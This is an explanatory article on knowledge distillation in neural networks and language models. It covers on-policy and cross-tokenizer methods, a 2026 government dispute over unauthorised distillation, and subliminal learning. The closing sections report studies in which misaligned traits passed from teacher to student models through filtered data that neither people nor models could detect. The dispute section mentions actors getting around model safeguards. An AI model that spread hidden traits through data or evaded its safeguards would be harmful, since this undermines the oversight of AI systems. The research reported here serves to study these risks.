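They also removed every 3 from the student's training images. The student still classified 877 of the 1,010 threes in the test set correctly. Most of its errors occurred because its bias for the class "3", a constant added to that logit, was far too low. After they raised the bias by 3.5, the student recognised 98.6% of the threes. They chose this value because it gave the best performance on the test set, so the figure is somewhat inflated. But changing one constant could not have taught the student the shape of a 3, which it had learned from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits.

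The method also worked on a commercial speech recogniser. A single network identified 58.9% of short slices of sound correctly, and an ensemble of ten such networks identified 61.1%. A distilled network the same size as the single one identified 60.8%, a gain more than 80% as large as the ensemble's.

### Matching hidden layers

Outputs alone may not be enough to train a student that is much deeper than its teacher. Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, added a "hint" from one of the teacher's hidden layers. They chose a layer in the middle of each network and minimised

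L_hint = ½ ‖h_teacher(x) − r(h_student(x))‖²

where h is a layer's activation vector and r is a small trained map, called a regressor. The regressor is necessary because the student's layer is usually narrower than the teacher's. The student's activations don't have to equal the teacher's, but they must contain enough information for r to predict them.

The first stage of training uses the hint loss to train the regressor and the student's layers up to the chosen layer. The second stage uses the ordinary distillation loss to train the whole student, without the regressor.

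On CIFAR-10, Romero and colleagues trained the eleventh layer of a thin student to predict the second layer of a wide teacher. The student had about 2.5 million weights and the teacher 9 million, yet the student was more accurate, at 91.6% compared with 90.2%. It was also more accurate on CIFAR-100, at 65.0% compared with 63.5%. Romero and colleagues attribute this to the student's greater depth. Predicting the teacher's layer also helped. The same architecture reached only 88.2% on CIFAR-10 when they trained its intermediate layers to predict the labels instead. The experiment shows that layers at very different depths can be matched closely enough to be useful, though the regressor that mapped one layer to the other was trained for one pair of networks.

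### Training on texts written by the teacher

With language models, engineers can apply the distillation loss to the next-token probabilities at each position in a text. This requires the teacher's probabilities, which may number in the tens of thousands at each position. In 2016, Kim and Rush proposed a simpler method called sequence-level distillation, in which the teacher writes a complete response and the student learns to predict each of its tokens. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that the student then needs only the text.

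Such texts still convey the teacher's probabilities on average. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.87, it will write that token about 87 times in 100 attempts given the same preceding text. They also convey the teacher's style and confidence, and sometimes traits that nobody intended to pass on. *On-Policy Distillation* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, warns that a student can learn a teacher's style without matching its accuracy.

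The report also shows that the method needs a lot of text. After training on responses to 400,000 prompts, the base version of Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, solved 60% of the problems in AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Thinking Machines estimated by extrapolation that the model would need about two million prompts to reach 70%.

Another weakness of sequence-level distillation is that the student trains on the teacher's text but must continue from its own text when in use. If it has a 0.1% chance at each token of writing something the teacher would never write, it has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 tokens without doing so, and its training examples don't show how to recover. Song and Zheng cite a result from imitation learning that the total error can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the text's length.

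### On-policy distillation

On-policy distillation addresses this weakness by training the student on its own texts. Each training step works as follows:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes a response.
2. The teacher reads the response and computes the probability it would have given to each token, based on the tokens before it.
3. The training program compares the two models' probabilities for each token.
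4. It changes the student's weights to make a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.
5. The updated student writes new responses, and the process repeats.

The loss is the reverse KL divergence, added up over the tokens of the response and averaged over the student's responses:

L = E[Σ_t KL(q_t ‖ p_t)]

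Here q_t and p_t are the student's and the teacher's distributions for token t, both based on the student's text so far. The models must share a list of tokens for this comparison to work. To save computation, many implementations look only at the token y_t that the student actually wrote and calculate

log q_t(y_t) − log p_t(y_t)

The penalty for each token is the natural log of the ratio of the student's probability to the teacher's. Averaged over many samples from the student, this equals the KL divergence. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the penalty is 2.3. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gave it 0.6, the penalty is −1.1, which acts as a reward.

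In an example from Thinking Machines, the student had to work out how many ice cubes remained in a hot frying pan. It treated the question as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. Tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning received the largest penalties. The wrong final answer received no penalty, because it was predictable from the preceding tokens.

### Why the direction of the KL divergence matters

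Training a student on a teacher's texts minimises the forward KL divergence, KL(p‖q), which weights each disagreement between them by the teacher's probability p, while reverse KL uses the student's probability q. If the student can match the teacher exactly, both divergences can reach zero. Otherwise, minimising each one leads to a different approximation of the teacher.

Suppose a proof has two good ways to begin and one bad one, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. The table compares two imperfect students.

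| Student's probabilities | Forward KL(p‖q) | Reverse KL(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Forward KL is lower for the student that covers both good openings, even though that student chooses the bad one a third of the time, while reverse KL is lower for the student that almost always uses one good opening. Reverse KL is often better for a model that must produce a single sound solution, but it can reduce the variety of the student's answers.

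The direction of the divergence and the source of the text are separate choices. Song and Zheng point out that one can also calculate forward KL on text written by the student.

Reverse KL teaches slowly when the student almost never writes the token it ought to learn. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed a single training step in a simplified model. For a token that the student wrote with probability q, the change in q is proportional to the difference between the teacher's and student's log probabilities, multiplied by a factor between q(1 − q)² and twice that amount. The quantity q(1 − q)² is 0.148 for q = 1/3 but 0.001 for q = 0.001. The student also seldom writes such a token, so training has few chances to reinforce it.

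This can ruin a training run. In one experiment, the student and the teacher used different tokens to mark the end of a response. Training made the student's end token less likely but didn't teach it the teacher's, so its responses became longer and more repetitive. The two models' likely tokens still overlapped heavily, because the teacher also tended to repeat itself when continuing repetitive text. Giving both models the same end token solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues also proposed a more general remedy, which switches to forward KL wherever the student gives too little probability to the teacher's likely tokens. Across three student sizes, this raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 percentage points in mathematics and by 2.9 to 3.4 points in programming.

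### The cost compared with reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model also learns from its own attempts, but it typically receives one score for a whole response, such as whether the final answer is correct. On-policy distillation provides a score for every token. Thinking Machines cites figures from the developers of Qwen3, who tried both methods on a model that had already learned from a teacher's texts:

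| Further training | AIME 2024 | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 |

In its own version of the experiment, Thinking Machines raised its student from 60% to 70% in about 150 training steps. It estimated that this took between a ninth and a thirtieth of the computation needed to reach 70% with more teacher-written text. The one-ninth estimate applies if the text already exists, while the one-thirtieth estimate includes the computation needed to write it. Both estimates rely on the extrapolation to two million prompts.

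To compare distillation directly with reinforcement learning, Thinking Machines trained a base model with reinforcement learning, then used the trained model as a teacher for the original base model. The student matched the teacher in fewer than 10 steps, while reinforcement learning had taken 70. Because distillation also worked with shorter responses and smaller batches, it used 50 to 100 times less compute overall.

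Reinforcement learning is still needed, because it produced the teacher in the last experiment, and the comparison leaves out the computation this took. Thinking Machines suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to search for good strategies, whereas distillation only has to copy the strategy that the search found.

The same method can restore abilities that a model has lost. After Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, its score on a test of company knowledge rose from 18% to 36%, but its IFEval score fell from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher brought IFEval back up to 83%. The knowledge score also rose, to 41%, even though this stage used no company documents.

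### When a better teacher does not help

A teacher with higher test scores can still fail to improve a student. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, studied such failures on competition mathematics and identified two conditions for success. The models must have compatible "thinking patterns", and the teacher must offer something the student has not seen in training.

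Li and colleagues measure compatibility by the overlap between the models' likely tokens. At each position in the student's text, they list each model's 16 most likely next tokens and calculate the share that appears in both lists. If 12 tokens appear in both, the overlap is 75%.

One experiment tested whether a teacher and student need compatible patterns by training the base version of Qwen3-1.7B with two teachers of broadly similar ability. One was the standard Qwen3-4B, and the other was the base version of Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning. The second teacher had a higher initial overlap with the student and produced better results. The overlaps later converged, but the gap in performance remained.

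To test whether a teacher must offer new knowledge, Li and colleagues compared teachers from the same family, with and without additional reinforcement learning. One student was R1-Distill-1.5B, which DeepSeek had trained on texts from its reasoning model R1. The larger R1-Distill-7B helped little as a teacher. A version of the 7B model with further reinforcement learning helped much more, and the student closed a larger share of the gap to it. The same pattern appeared in the Qwen family. They conclude that a larger model trained on the same data may score higher simply because it fits the data better, so a smaller model has little to learn from it.

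In successful training runs, the student's likely tokens increasingly overlapped with the teacher's. When R1-Distill-1.5B learned from JustRL-1.5B, a version of itself trained further with reinforcement learning, the overlap rose from about 72% to more than 91%, and the student closed over 80% of the performance gap. The shared tokens accounted for 97% to 99% of both models' probability, and training on these tokens alone worked nearly as well as training on all 16 of the student's likely tokens. With R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, neither the overlap nor the student's accuracy improved, although this teacher was slightly better at mathematics than JustRL-1.5B.

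Li and colleagues then reversed the direction of teaching, using JustRL-1.5B as the student and its own earlier version, R1-Distill-1.5B, as the teacher. The student fell back almost exactly to its level before reinforcement learning. When they used R1-Distill-7B instead, the student fell to about the same level along a nearly identical path, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the student had at the start. On-policy distillation made the student worse by making it more like its teacher.

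Li and colleagues infer that the two teachers give nearly the same probabilities on the student's texts. Similar learning curves are indirect evidence for this, and the experiment covered only one student and one subject. But it rules out the assumption that a teacher's test score predicts the direction in which a student will move.

Incompatible patterns are easier to fix than a lack of new knowledge. Li and colleagues first trained a student on 200,000 responses written by the teacher, then switched to on-policy distillation. This raised the initial overlap and gave better final results than on-policy distillation alone. Wording the prompts like those in the teacher's own training also helped.

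Long responses caused problems even when the teacher and student were compatible. Training worked best when responses were limited to about 3,000 to 7,000 tokens, while runs with limits of 10,000 or 15,000 became unstable late in training. One reason may be that the teacher evaluates text less and less like its own as the response gets longer. When the teacher took over a student's response after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but when it took over after 16,000 tokens, the difference was only 2 points.

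### The capacity gap

A student network has difficulty learning from a much more capable teacher, a problem known as the capacity gap. The problem predates on-policy distillation, and researchers have sometimes dealt with it by placing a medium-sized network between the teacher and the student.

Busbridge and colleagues (2025) described the effect with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many training runs. According to Song and Zheng, these laws predict the student's loss on new text from three quantities:

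- N_S, the number of weights in the student, not counting its embeddings
- D_S, the number of tokens used for distillation
- L_T, the teacher's own loss on new text.

In the family of models studied, the teacher's size and training affected the student only through L_T. For a fixed student and a fixed number of tokens, improving the teacher helps up to a point, then makes the student worse. That point depends on the training budget, not only on model size. The laws describe distillation on ordinary web text during pretraining, and they may not apply to on-policy distillation, where the text changes as the student learns.

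A similar effect occurs in on-policy distillation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, trained the base version of Qwen3-1.7B with four teachers. The strongest, a 4B model trained with reinforcement learning, produced the worst results, with the student's accuracy on AIME 2025 staying near 2%. The best teacher was a 1.7B model with the same kind of training.

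Wang and colleagues traced the failure to the teacher's scores, which were higher on average for the student's wrong answers than for its right ones. This does not explain the results of Li and colleagues, whose unsuccessful teacher, R1-Distill-7B, scored correct responses higher than incorrect ones about as reliably as the successful teacher did. They suspect that its scores for different tokens pushed the student's weights in conflicting directions, but they have not tested this.

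Wang and colleagues also asked whether on-policy distillation helps a student solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on familiar kinds. They let models attempt each problem up to 1,024 times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. The distilled students were clearly better than the base model with up to 64 attempts, but with more attempts the base model caught up. In these experiments, distillation mainly made the student more likely to produce solutions it could already find occasionally. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' analysis, in which reverse KL has little effect on tokens the student almost never writes. It may also explain why developers often start by training the student on text written by the teacher, which can introduce such tokens directly.

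### Student texts collected in advance

On-policy distillation takes a lot of compute, partly because the student must keep generating new responses. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (October 2026), Zhao, Fu and colleagues tested whether these new responses are necessary. In their alternative, Semi-OPD, the student generates all its responses before training starts, and the teacher scores them once. The student's probabilities are still recalculated at every step, so the loss changes as the student learns.

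The comparison of the two methods covered 17 pairs of models, with teachers of up to 235 billion weights. At the end of training, Semi-OPD was ahead in 14 pairs, by up to 13 percentage points, and behind in the other three, by 0.1 to 2.6 points. It was also up to 11.4 times faster.

Semi-OPD's advantage over on-policy distillation was larger when the student and teacher had less initial overlap in their likely tokens (the correlation between overlap and advantage was −0.73). For a Qwen3-4B student and a 30B teacher with 62.5% overlap, Semi-OPD raised the student's average score on four mathematics competitions from 18.3% to 57.4%, while on-policy distillation raised it to 44.9%. Part of this difference came from response length, since the on-policy run allowed up to 16,000 tokens. When both methods were limited to about 4,000, Semi-OPD finished 4.2 points ahead. For a pair with 89.3% overlap,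 both methods reached 74.1%.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that training texts should be close to what both models would write. When the overlap is low, a student's responses tend to become longer and stranger during on-policy training, and the teacher's scores become less useful. Responses the student wrote at the start of training avoid this drift. They also worked better for training than the teacher's responses, so it still matters that the student writes the text, though an earlier version of the student can write it.

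This is a single study whose training data all came from mathematics, though the students also improved at programming. The method depends on a competent student. When Zhao and colleagues started from a base model, its initial responses were too poor to learn from, and on-policy distillation did better.

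## Can a student learn from a teacher with a different vocabulary or architecture?

Distillation lets the student have any internal architecture, but most of the methods above compare the two models' probabilities token by token. Both models must therefore split text into the same tokens, and models from different companies usually split it differently. For example, Llama 3 treats the number 120 as a single token, while Qwen splits it into 1, 2 and 0.

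This causes two problems for a Llama student with a Qwen teacher. Qwen has no token for 120, so it has no single probability to compare with the student's. The tokens after the number also fall at different positions in the two models' sequences, because the number takes up one position for Llama and three for Qwen.

A third problem, which is harder to notice, is that a teacher's tokenizer can keep it from predicting the correct next character. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (Phan, Khisti and Ullrich, 2025) gives the example of a Llama teacher given the text "111+11=12". The correct next character is 2, but the teacher never predicts it, because Llama's tokenizer always turns 122 into a single token. A student that reads text byte by byte would learn from this teacher that 2 is wrong.

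### Matching probabilities by rank

Universal Logit Distillation (ULD), which Boizard and colleagues introduced in 2024, sorts each model's probabilities from largest to smallest and compares those of equal rank:

L = Σ_i |p_(i) − q_(i)|

Here p_(i) is the teacher's i-th largest probability and q_(i) is the student's. The two lists are now comparable, but the loss ignores which tokens the probabilities belong to. If the teacher gives 0.7 to "1", 0.2 to "2" and 0.1 to "3", while the student gives 0.7 to "%", 0.2 to "the" and 0.1 to "cat", the loss is zero. Engineers combine this loss with ordinary training on text.

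GOLD, a 2025 method from the AI company Hugging Face, uses KL divergence for tokens that both models have and matches only the rest by rank. In *X-Token*, Sreenivas, Hanasoge and colleagues (2026) found a case in which this seriously harms the student's performance. Llama has 1,100 tokens for numbers with two or three digits, and Qwen has none of them. GOLD's KL term pushes the student's probability towards the shared tokens, and so away from these numbers. A Llama student with one billion weights solved only 2.6% of GSM8K's word problems after learning from a Qwen teacher with GOLD. It solved 10.3% after training on the same text without a teacher, and 14.6% with ULD. When the teacher was Phi-4-mini, which has tokens for these numbers, GOLD reached 16.5%.

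Sreenivas and colleagues instead spread the student's probability for each token over the teacher tokens that spell it. For the token "120", the initial weights are 0.9 for "1", 0.09 for "2" and 0.009 for "0". The first digit gets the most weight because the teacher predicts it next. This method raised the score with the Qwen teacher to 15.5%, but in shorter training runs its average lead over the best competitor never exceeded 0.6 points.

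### Comparing chunks of text

Two models with different tokenizers can still assign a probability to the same piece of text. *Universal Cross-Tokenizer Distillation via Approximate Likelihood Matching* (Minixhofer, Vulić and Ponti, 2025) uses this to compare models without matching their vocabularies. Its method, ALM, splits a text wherever both models have a token boundary and compares the probabilities they assign to the resulting chunks.

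Suppose the Qwen teacher gives "1" a probability of 0.6, then "2" a probability of 0.5 and "0" a probability of 0.8. Its probability for the chunk 120 is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24. The Llama student gives its single token a probability of 0.10. An ordinary KL divergence would also need the probability of every other possible chunk, and there are infinitely many. ALM therefore considers only two outcomes, this chunk and anything else:

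L = p_T log(p_T / p_S) + (1 − p_T) log((1 − p_T) / (1 − p_S))

With p_T = 0.24 and p_S = 0.10, the loss is 0.21 − 0.13 = 0.08. It falls to zero when the student's probability reaches 0.24. (The full method first raises both probabilities to the power 1/τ, where τ is a temperature, and also allows measures other than KL.)

The two models' probabilities for the same chunk can still differ in meaning, because a token can carry information about the text that follows it. If a tokenizer has a token for "World", the token "Worl" implies that the next letter is not d. ALM reduces this bias by multiplying the chunk's probability by the probability that a space, line break or similar character comes next. A more basic limitation of ALM is that the student receives one number per chunk, whereas ordinary distillation provides one for every token in the vocabulary at each position.

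Minixhofer and colleagues used ALM to give existing models a new tokenizer. The original model was the teacher, and a copy with the new tokenizer was the student. The table shows average scores on seven benchmarks. "Text alone" means ordinary next-token training on the same data.

| Model and new tokenizer | Original model | Text alone | ALM | ALM and text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2 tokens | 58.0 | 51.6 | 55.1 | 54.9 |
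| Gemma 2 2B, bytes | 58.0 | 46.5 | 50.6 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen2 tokens | 59.3 | 55.7 | 58.6 | 58.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, bytes | 59.3 | 52.6 | 52.0 | 53.5 |

Llama lost less than a point when it was switched to Qwen2's tokens. Switching to bytes was much harder, and with ALM alone Llama's instruction-following score fell from 76.6 to 49.2. All of this took only about 0.6 billion tokens of training.

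ALM helped less when the teacher was a different model. Minixhofer and colleagues distilled an eight-billion-weight Llama model specialised in mathematics into Gemma 2 2B. The student averaged 53.3% on two mathematics tests, compared with 51.7% for a student trained on the text alone and 74.6% for the teacher.

*Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extended chunk comparison to on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text. In one example, the Llama student wrote 120 as a single token, with a log probability of −9.2. The Qwen teacher splits 120 into three tokens, one per digit, and their log probabilities of −1.81, −1.26 and −4.04 add up to about −7.1. The student's reward for the token is the difference, about 2.1.

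The reverse case needs another step, because one teacher token can correspond to several student tokens. The method then divides the teacher's log probability in proportion to the student's own:

log q_i = (L_T / L_S) log p_i

where L_T and L_S are the teacher's and student's log probabilities for the whole chunk, p_i is the student's probability for token i and q_i is the target. In the same example, Qwen had one token for an ellipsis followed by a bracket, with a log probability of −15.91. Llama used two tokens, which received targets of −7.56 and −8.35. This division preserves the total but assumes that the student already knows which part of the chunk is harder to predict.

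Niu and colleagues first trained Llama 3.1 8B on 400,000 written solutions, then used Qwen3-8B as an on-policy teacher for 20,000 more prompts. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 38.5% to 44.4%, while ALM raised it only to 39.0%. The average gain across six benchmarks was 5.6 points, about the same as the 5.5 points for a Qwen student that shared its teacher's tokenizer. Part of the Llama student's gain on one benchmark, GPQA-Diamond, may come from answering in the right format, because it began at 1.5% on a multiple-choice test where guessing would give about 25%. The cross-tokenizer gain is still larger without that test, but the two students started from very different levels, so the comparison does not prove that a tokenizer mismatch is harmless.

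### Working with bytes

All of these tokenizers encode the same bytes, the units in which computers store text. Knowing the teacher's probability for any sequence of bytes would therefore be enough to calculate its probability for any sequence of the student's tokens.

Phan and colleagues showed how to do this exactly for byte-pair encoding, the usual way of building a tokenizer. Suppose the teacher has the tokens `a`, `b`, `ab` and `aba`, and the student has all of them except `aba`. The student's sequence `[a, ab]` could then match either the teacher's `[a, ab]` or the beginning of the teacher's `[a, aba]`, so its correct probability is the sum of the teacher's probabilities for those two sequences. This takes little computation when the student's vocabulary is a reduced version of the teacher's. In general, the number of sequences can grow exponentially, so Phan and colleagues keep only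 the likely ones. Even then, scoring a single token takes about half a second.

They tested the approximation on GSM8K with a Qwen2.5 mathematics model as the teacher and Gemma 2 2B as the student. The student started at 52.3%. It scored 47.9% after training on text alone, 53.5% with ALM and text, and 55.6% with the byte-based scores and text.

*Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a faster way to give the student a full distribution. The method, BPM, assigns each teacher token's probability to the longest student token that the teacher token starts with. If the teacher gives "bell" 0.17 and "bells" 0.09, and the student has no token for "bells", the student's target for "bell" is 0.26. When a student token covers several teacher tokens, BPM multiplies the teacher's probabilities, as ALM does. The targets are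 exact at more than 99% of positions.

This exactness unexpectedly made the student worse at programming. Tokenizers group spaces differently, so the teacher's probabilities at these positions partly reflected how its own tokenizer groups them. The student learned from them as if they showed only how far to indent the code. In one run, the share of its programs that passed their tests fell from 49% to 9%, while its performance in mathematics was unaffected. Excluding positions where the student's token contained only spaces or tabs, about 3.5% of those compared in code, prevented the drop, but excluding the same number of random positions did not.

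### From a transformer to a recurrent network

Distillation can work between different architectures, but a student that has to learn everything from the teacher's outputs needs a lot of data. Engineers who convert a transformer into a recurrent network therefore keep most of the transformer's weights and replace only the attention blocks.

A transformer's attention block can look back at every earlier token, so its memory grows with the length of the text. A recurrent layer instead summarises the past in a state of fixed size. State-space models such as Mamba are a recent type, and their basic calculation is

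h_t = A_t h_(t−1) + B_t x_t

y_t = C_t h_t

where x_t is the input for token t, h_t is the state and y_t is the output. Both kinds of layer mix information between tokens, so one can write each as a matrix whose entry in row t and column s is the influence of token s on token t.

Bick and colleagues used this correspondence in MOHAWK, a method from 2024 that works from the inside of the network outwards:

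1. Train each recurrent layer so that its mixing matrix resembles that of the attention block it will replace.
2. Train each new block to produce the same output vectors as the old one, given the same input.
3. Copy the teacher's remaining weights, including its feed-forward blocks, and train the whole student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities.

They converted Phi-1.5, a small transformer, with three billion tokens, less than 1% of what training such a model from scratch usually takes. In 2025, Goldstein and colleagues reduced the number of tokens further with RADLADS, which first matches the outputs of the attention blocks and then the final probabilities. With 350 to 700 million tokens, they converted Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion weights into recurrent models whose quality stayed close to that of the originals.

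A recurrent student cannot copy an attention-based teacher's unlimited access to earlier text. Suppose token 3 must retrieve the value of token 1, and token 4 must retrieve the value of token 2. An attention block can do both. A recurrent layer whose state is a single number cannot, because after token 2 that number would have to hold two independent values. Two numbers are enough for this example, and in general a state of N numbers can pass on at most N independent values in this way. Real states are much larger, so the loss matters mainly when a task requires looking up exact details in a long text. Hybrid models reduce this loss by keeping a few attention blocks.

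### Learning from text alone

Plain text avoids the tokenizer problem because the student splits the teacher's text with its own tokenizer. It requires neither the teacher's weights nor its probabilities, so it is the most portable of these channels, and the only one available when a company sells access to a model but provides only its written answers.

Wang and colleagues measured how much performance a student loses by learning only from a teacher's texts. They trained the same student, Qwen3.5-2B, with three teachers, using either the teachers' texts alone or BPM. The scores are averages over six tests of mathematics and programming.

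| Teacher | Teacher's score | Student before training | Text alone | BPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.4 | 24.7 | 33.8 | 39.0 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 63.0 | 24.7 | 34.9 | 41.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 65.4 | 24.7 | 26.4 | 38.7 |

Training on text alone produced more than 60% of BPM's improvement with the first two teachers, but only 12% with the third. The BPM students also learned from their own texts, so the teachers' probabilities are not the only cause of the difference between the two methods.

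More text can make up for some of what is missing. Niu and colleagues estimated that their Llama student would have needed 482,000 more written solutions, and 24 times as much computation, to match the gain from 20,000 on-policy prompts. They extrapolated from only two measurements, so the estimate is rough.

### The dispute over American models

On September 8, 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published an advisory about Chinese companies' distillation of American AI models. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation*. They also accused the companies of disguising their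 access, violating terms of use and sharing premium subscriptions bought in bulk (Chan, 2026, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*).

The White House had made a similar accusation in April. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in a memo that mostly China-based actors were using proxy accounts and getting around the models' safeguards, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

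China's government rejected the advisory the next day. The foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and said the country's progress came from its own work. The commerce ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if the US acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). Distillation is common, but that does not answer the charge that the companies obtained the text without permission.

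The two governments also disagree about how much the companies gained. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The number of tokens does not settle this. The 400,000 solutions that Niu and colleagues used contained at most about 6.6 billion tokens, and a student trained on them solved 38.5% of AIME 2024. Billions of tokens of good text can therefore greatly improve a model that is already pretrained, but pretraining itself takes trillions. Measuring how much the Chinese models gained from American ones would require comparing them with versions trained without the disputed text.

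## What else passes from teacher to student?

A student can acquire traits that its teacher's text does not appear to contain. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with lists of numbers. The full study appeared in Nature in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

### Owls and lists of numbers

The main experiment works as follows:

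1. Give a language model a system prompt (instructions placed before a conversation) that tells it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. Discard every answer that breaks a strict format, so that only numbers remain.
4. Fine-tune the original model on these lists, without the owl prompt. The result is the student.
5. Ask the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

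With GPT-4.1, students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026).

Harmful traits can pass in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a misaligned teacher, trained on insecure code, to write lists of numbers. Students trained on these lists gave harmful answers to ordinary questions, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The same happened with solutions to mathematics problems, although the researchers kept only correct ones with harmless reasoning.

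Language models asked to find the hidden traits in the data could not do so reliably, and neither could the researchers, which is some evidence that the filters did not miss anything. Better evidence is that lists from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. If the lists had contained an ordinary hint about owls, the Qwen student should have been able to learn from it too. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint. Later work has found some transfer between different base models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects, as Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) note in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*.

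Abilities can pass from teacher to student, as well as simple traits such as a favourite animal. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated instructions, and a student was trained on those answers. The student's score at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the teacher scored 95.2%. The student could already count letters to some extent, so the training strengthened an existing ability.

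### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier. Their experiment resembles the one in which Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the student's training images, but it removes much more.

In one experiment, a teacher and a student network start with the same random weights. Each has ten outputs for the digits and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify handwritten digits using only the ten digit outputs. The student then receives images of random noise and learns to match the teacher's three auxiliary outputs. It never sees a digit, a label or the teacher's digit outputs, yet its own digit outputs classify handwritten digits much better than chance (about 10%). *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) reports an average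 accuracy of 55.3% over 100 repetitions of the experiment, with single runs between 26% and 76%.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) tested what the effect requires. In a similar network, the student reached 75.2% accuracy when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.5% when it did not. Training only the final weights that compute the auxiliary outputs left accuracy at 8.4%, the same as with no distillation. Training only the earlier weights, which the digit outputs also use, gave 73.1%. The digit skill therefore passes through the weights that both kinds of output share.

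### Why one small step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved that if a student and a teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small gradient step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are.

The main idea takes only a few lines. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights and θ₀ + δ the teacher's weights after a small amount of training. Let f(x; θ) be the outputs for an input x, and let J be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights, calculated at θ₀. For a small δ,

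f(x; θ₀ + δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + Jδ

so the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by Jδ. The student now takes a gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference. This changes its weights by

Δ = η JᵀJδ

The inner product of this change with the teacher's own change is

δ · Δ = η ‖Jδ‖²

A squared length cannot be negative, so to a first approximation the student never moves away from the teacher. It moves closer unless Jδ = 0, which means that training did not change the teacher's outputs for x. If δ came from a gradient step on the teacher's task, the student's step also reduces the loss on that task.

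The argument needs the same J twice, first to convert the teacher's change in weights into a change in outputs, then to convert the difference in outputs back into a change in weights. Networks with different starting weights have different derivatives, so the result is no longer a square and the student can move in any direction.

For example, suppose a network computes h = wx and has a digit output equal to h and an auxiliary output equal to 2h. The teacher and student both start with w = 1, and training on the digit output changes the teacher's w to 1.1. For x = 1, the teacher's auxiliary output is now 2.2 and the student's is 2. A training step of size 0.1 towards 2.2 changes the student's w to 1.04, so its digit output also rises from 1 to 1.04. If another student's auxiliary output is −2h, that output starts at −2, and a step of the same size towards 2.2 changes w to 0.16, further from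 the teacher's 1.1.

The theorem covers only one step, but the digit students took about 300. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared two gradients throughout training, one for matching the auxiliary outputs and one for classifying digits. The gradients pointed partly in the same direction on 78% of steps, but were almost at right angles on average, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.0075. Yet when Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component wherever the gradients agreed, accuracy fell from 55.3% to 10.1%, although the student matched the auxiliary outputs just as well.

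The theorem does not directly explain the owl experiment, in which the teacher had the same weights as the untrained student and differed only in its prompt. It also does not guarantee that a step towards the teacher will be large enough to change a student's answers.

### Tokens and steering vectors

Researchers have proposed several explanations of how numbers can transmit a preference for an animal. Zur and colleagues suggest in the Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* that some tokens become entangled during training, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of "087". Entanglement is plausible because a language model has far more tokens than dimensions in its residual stream, so it cannot adjust every token's logit independently. A teacher prompted to love owls would then write "087" more often, and a student that learned to write "087" would also become more likely to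 say "owl".

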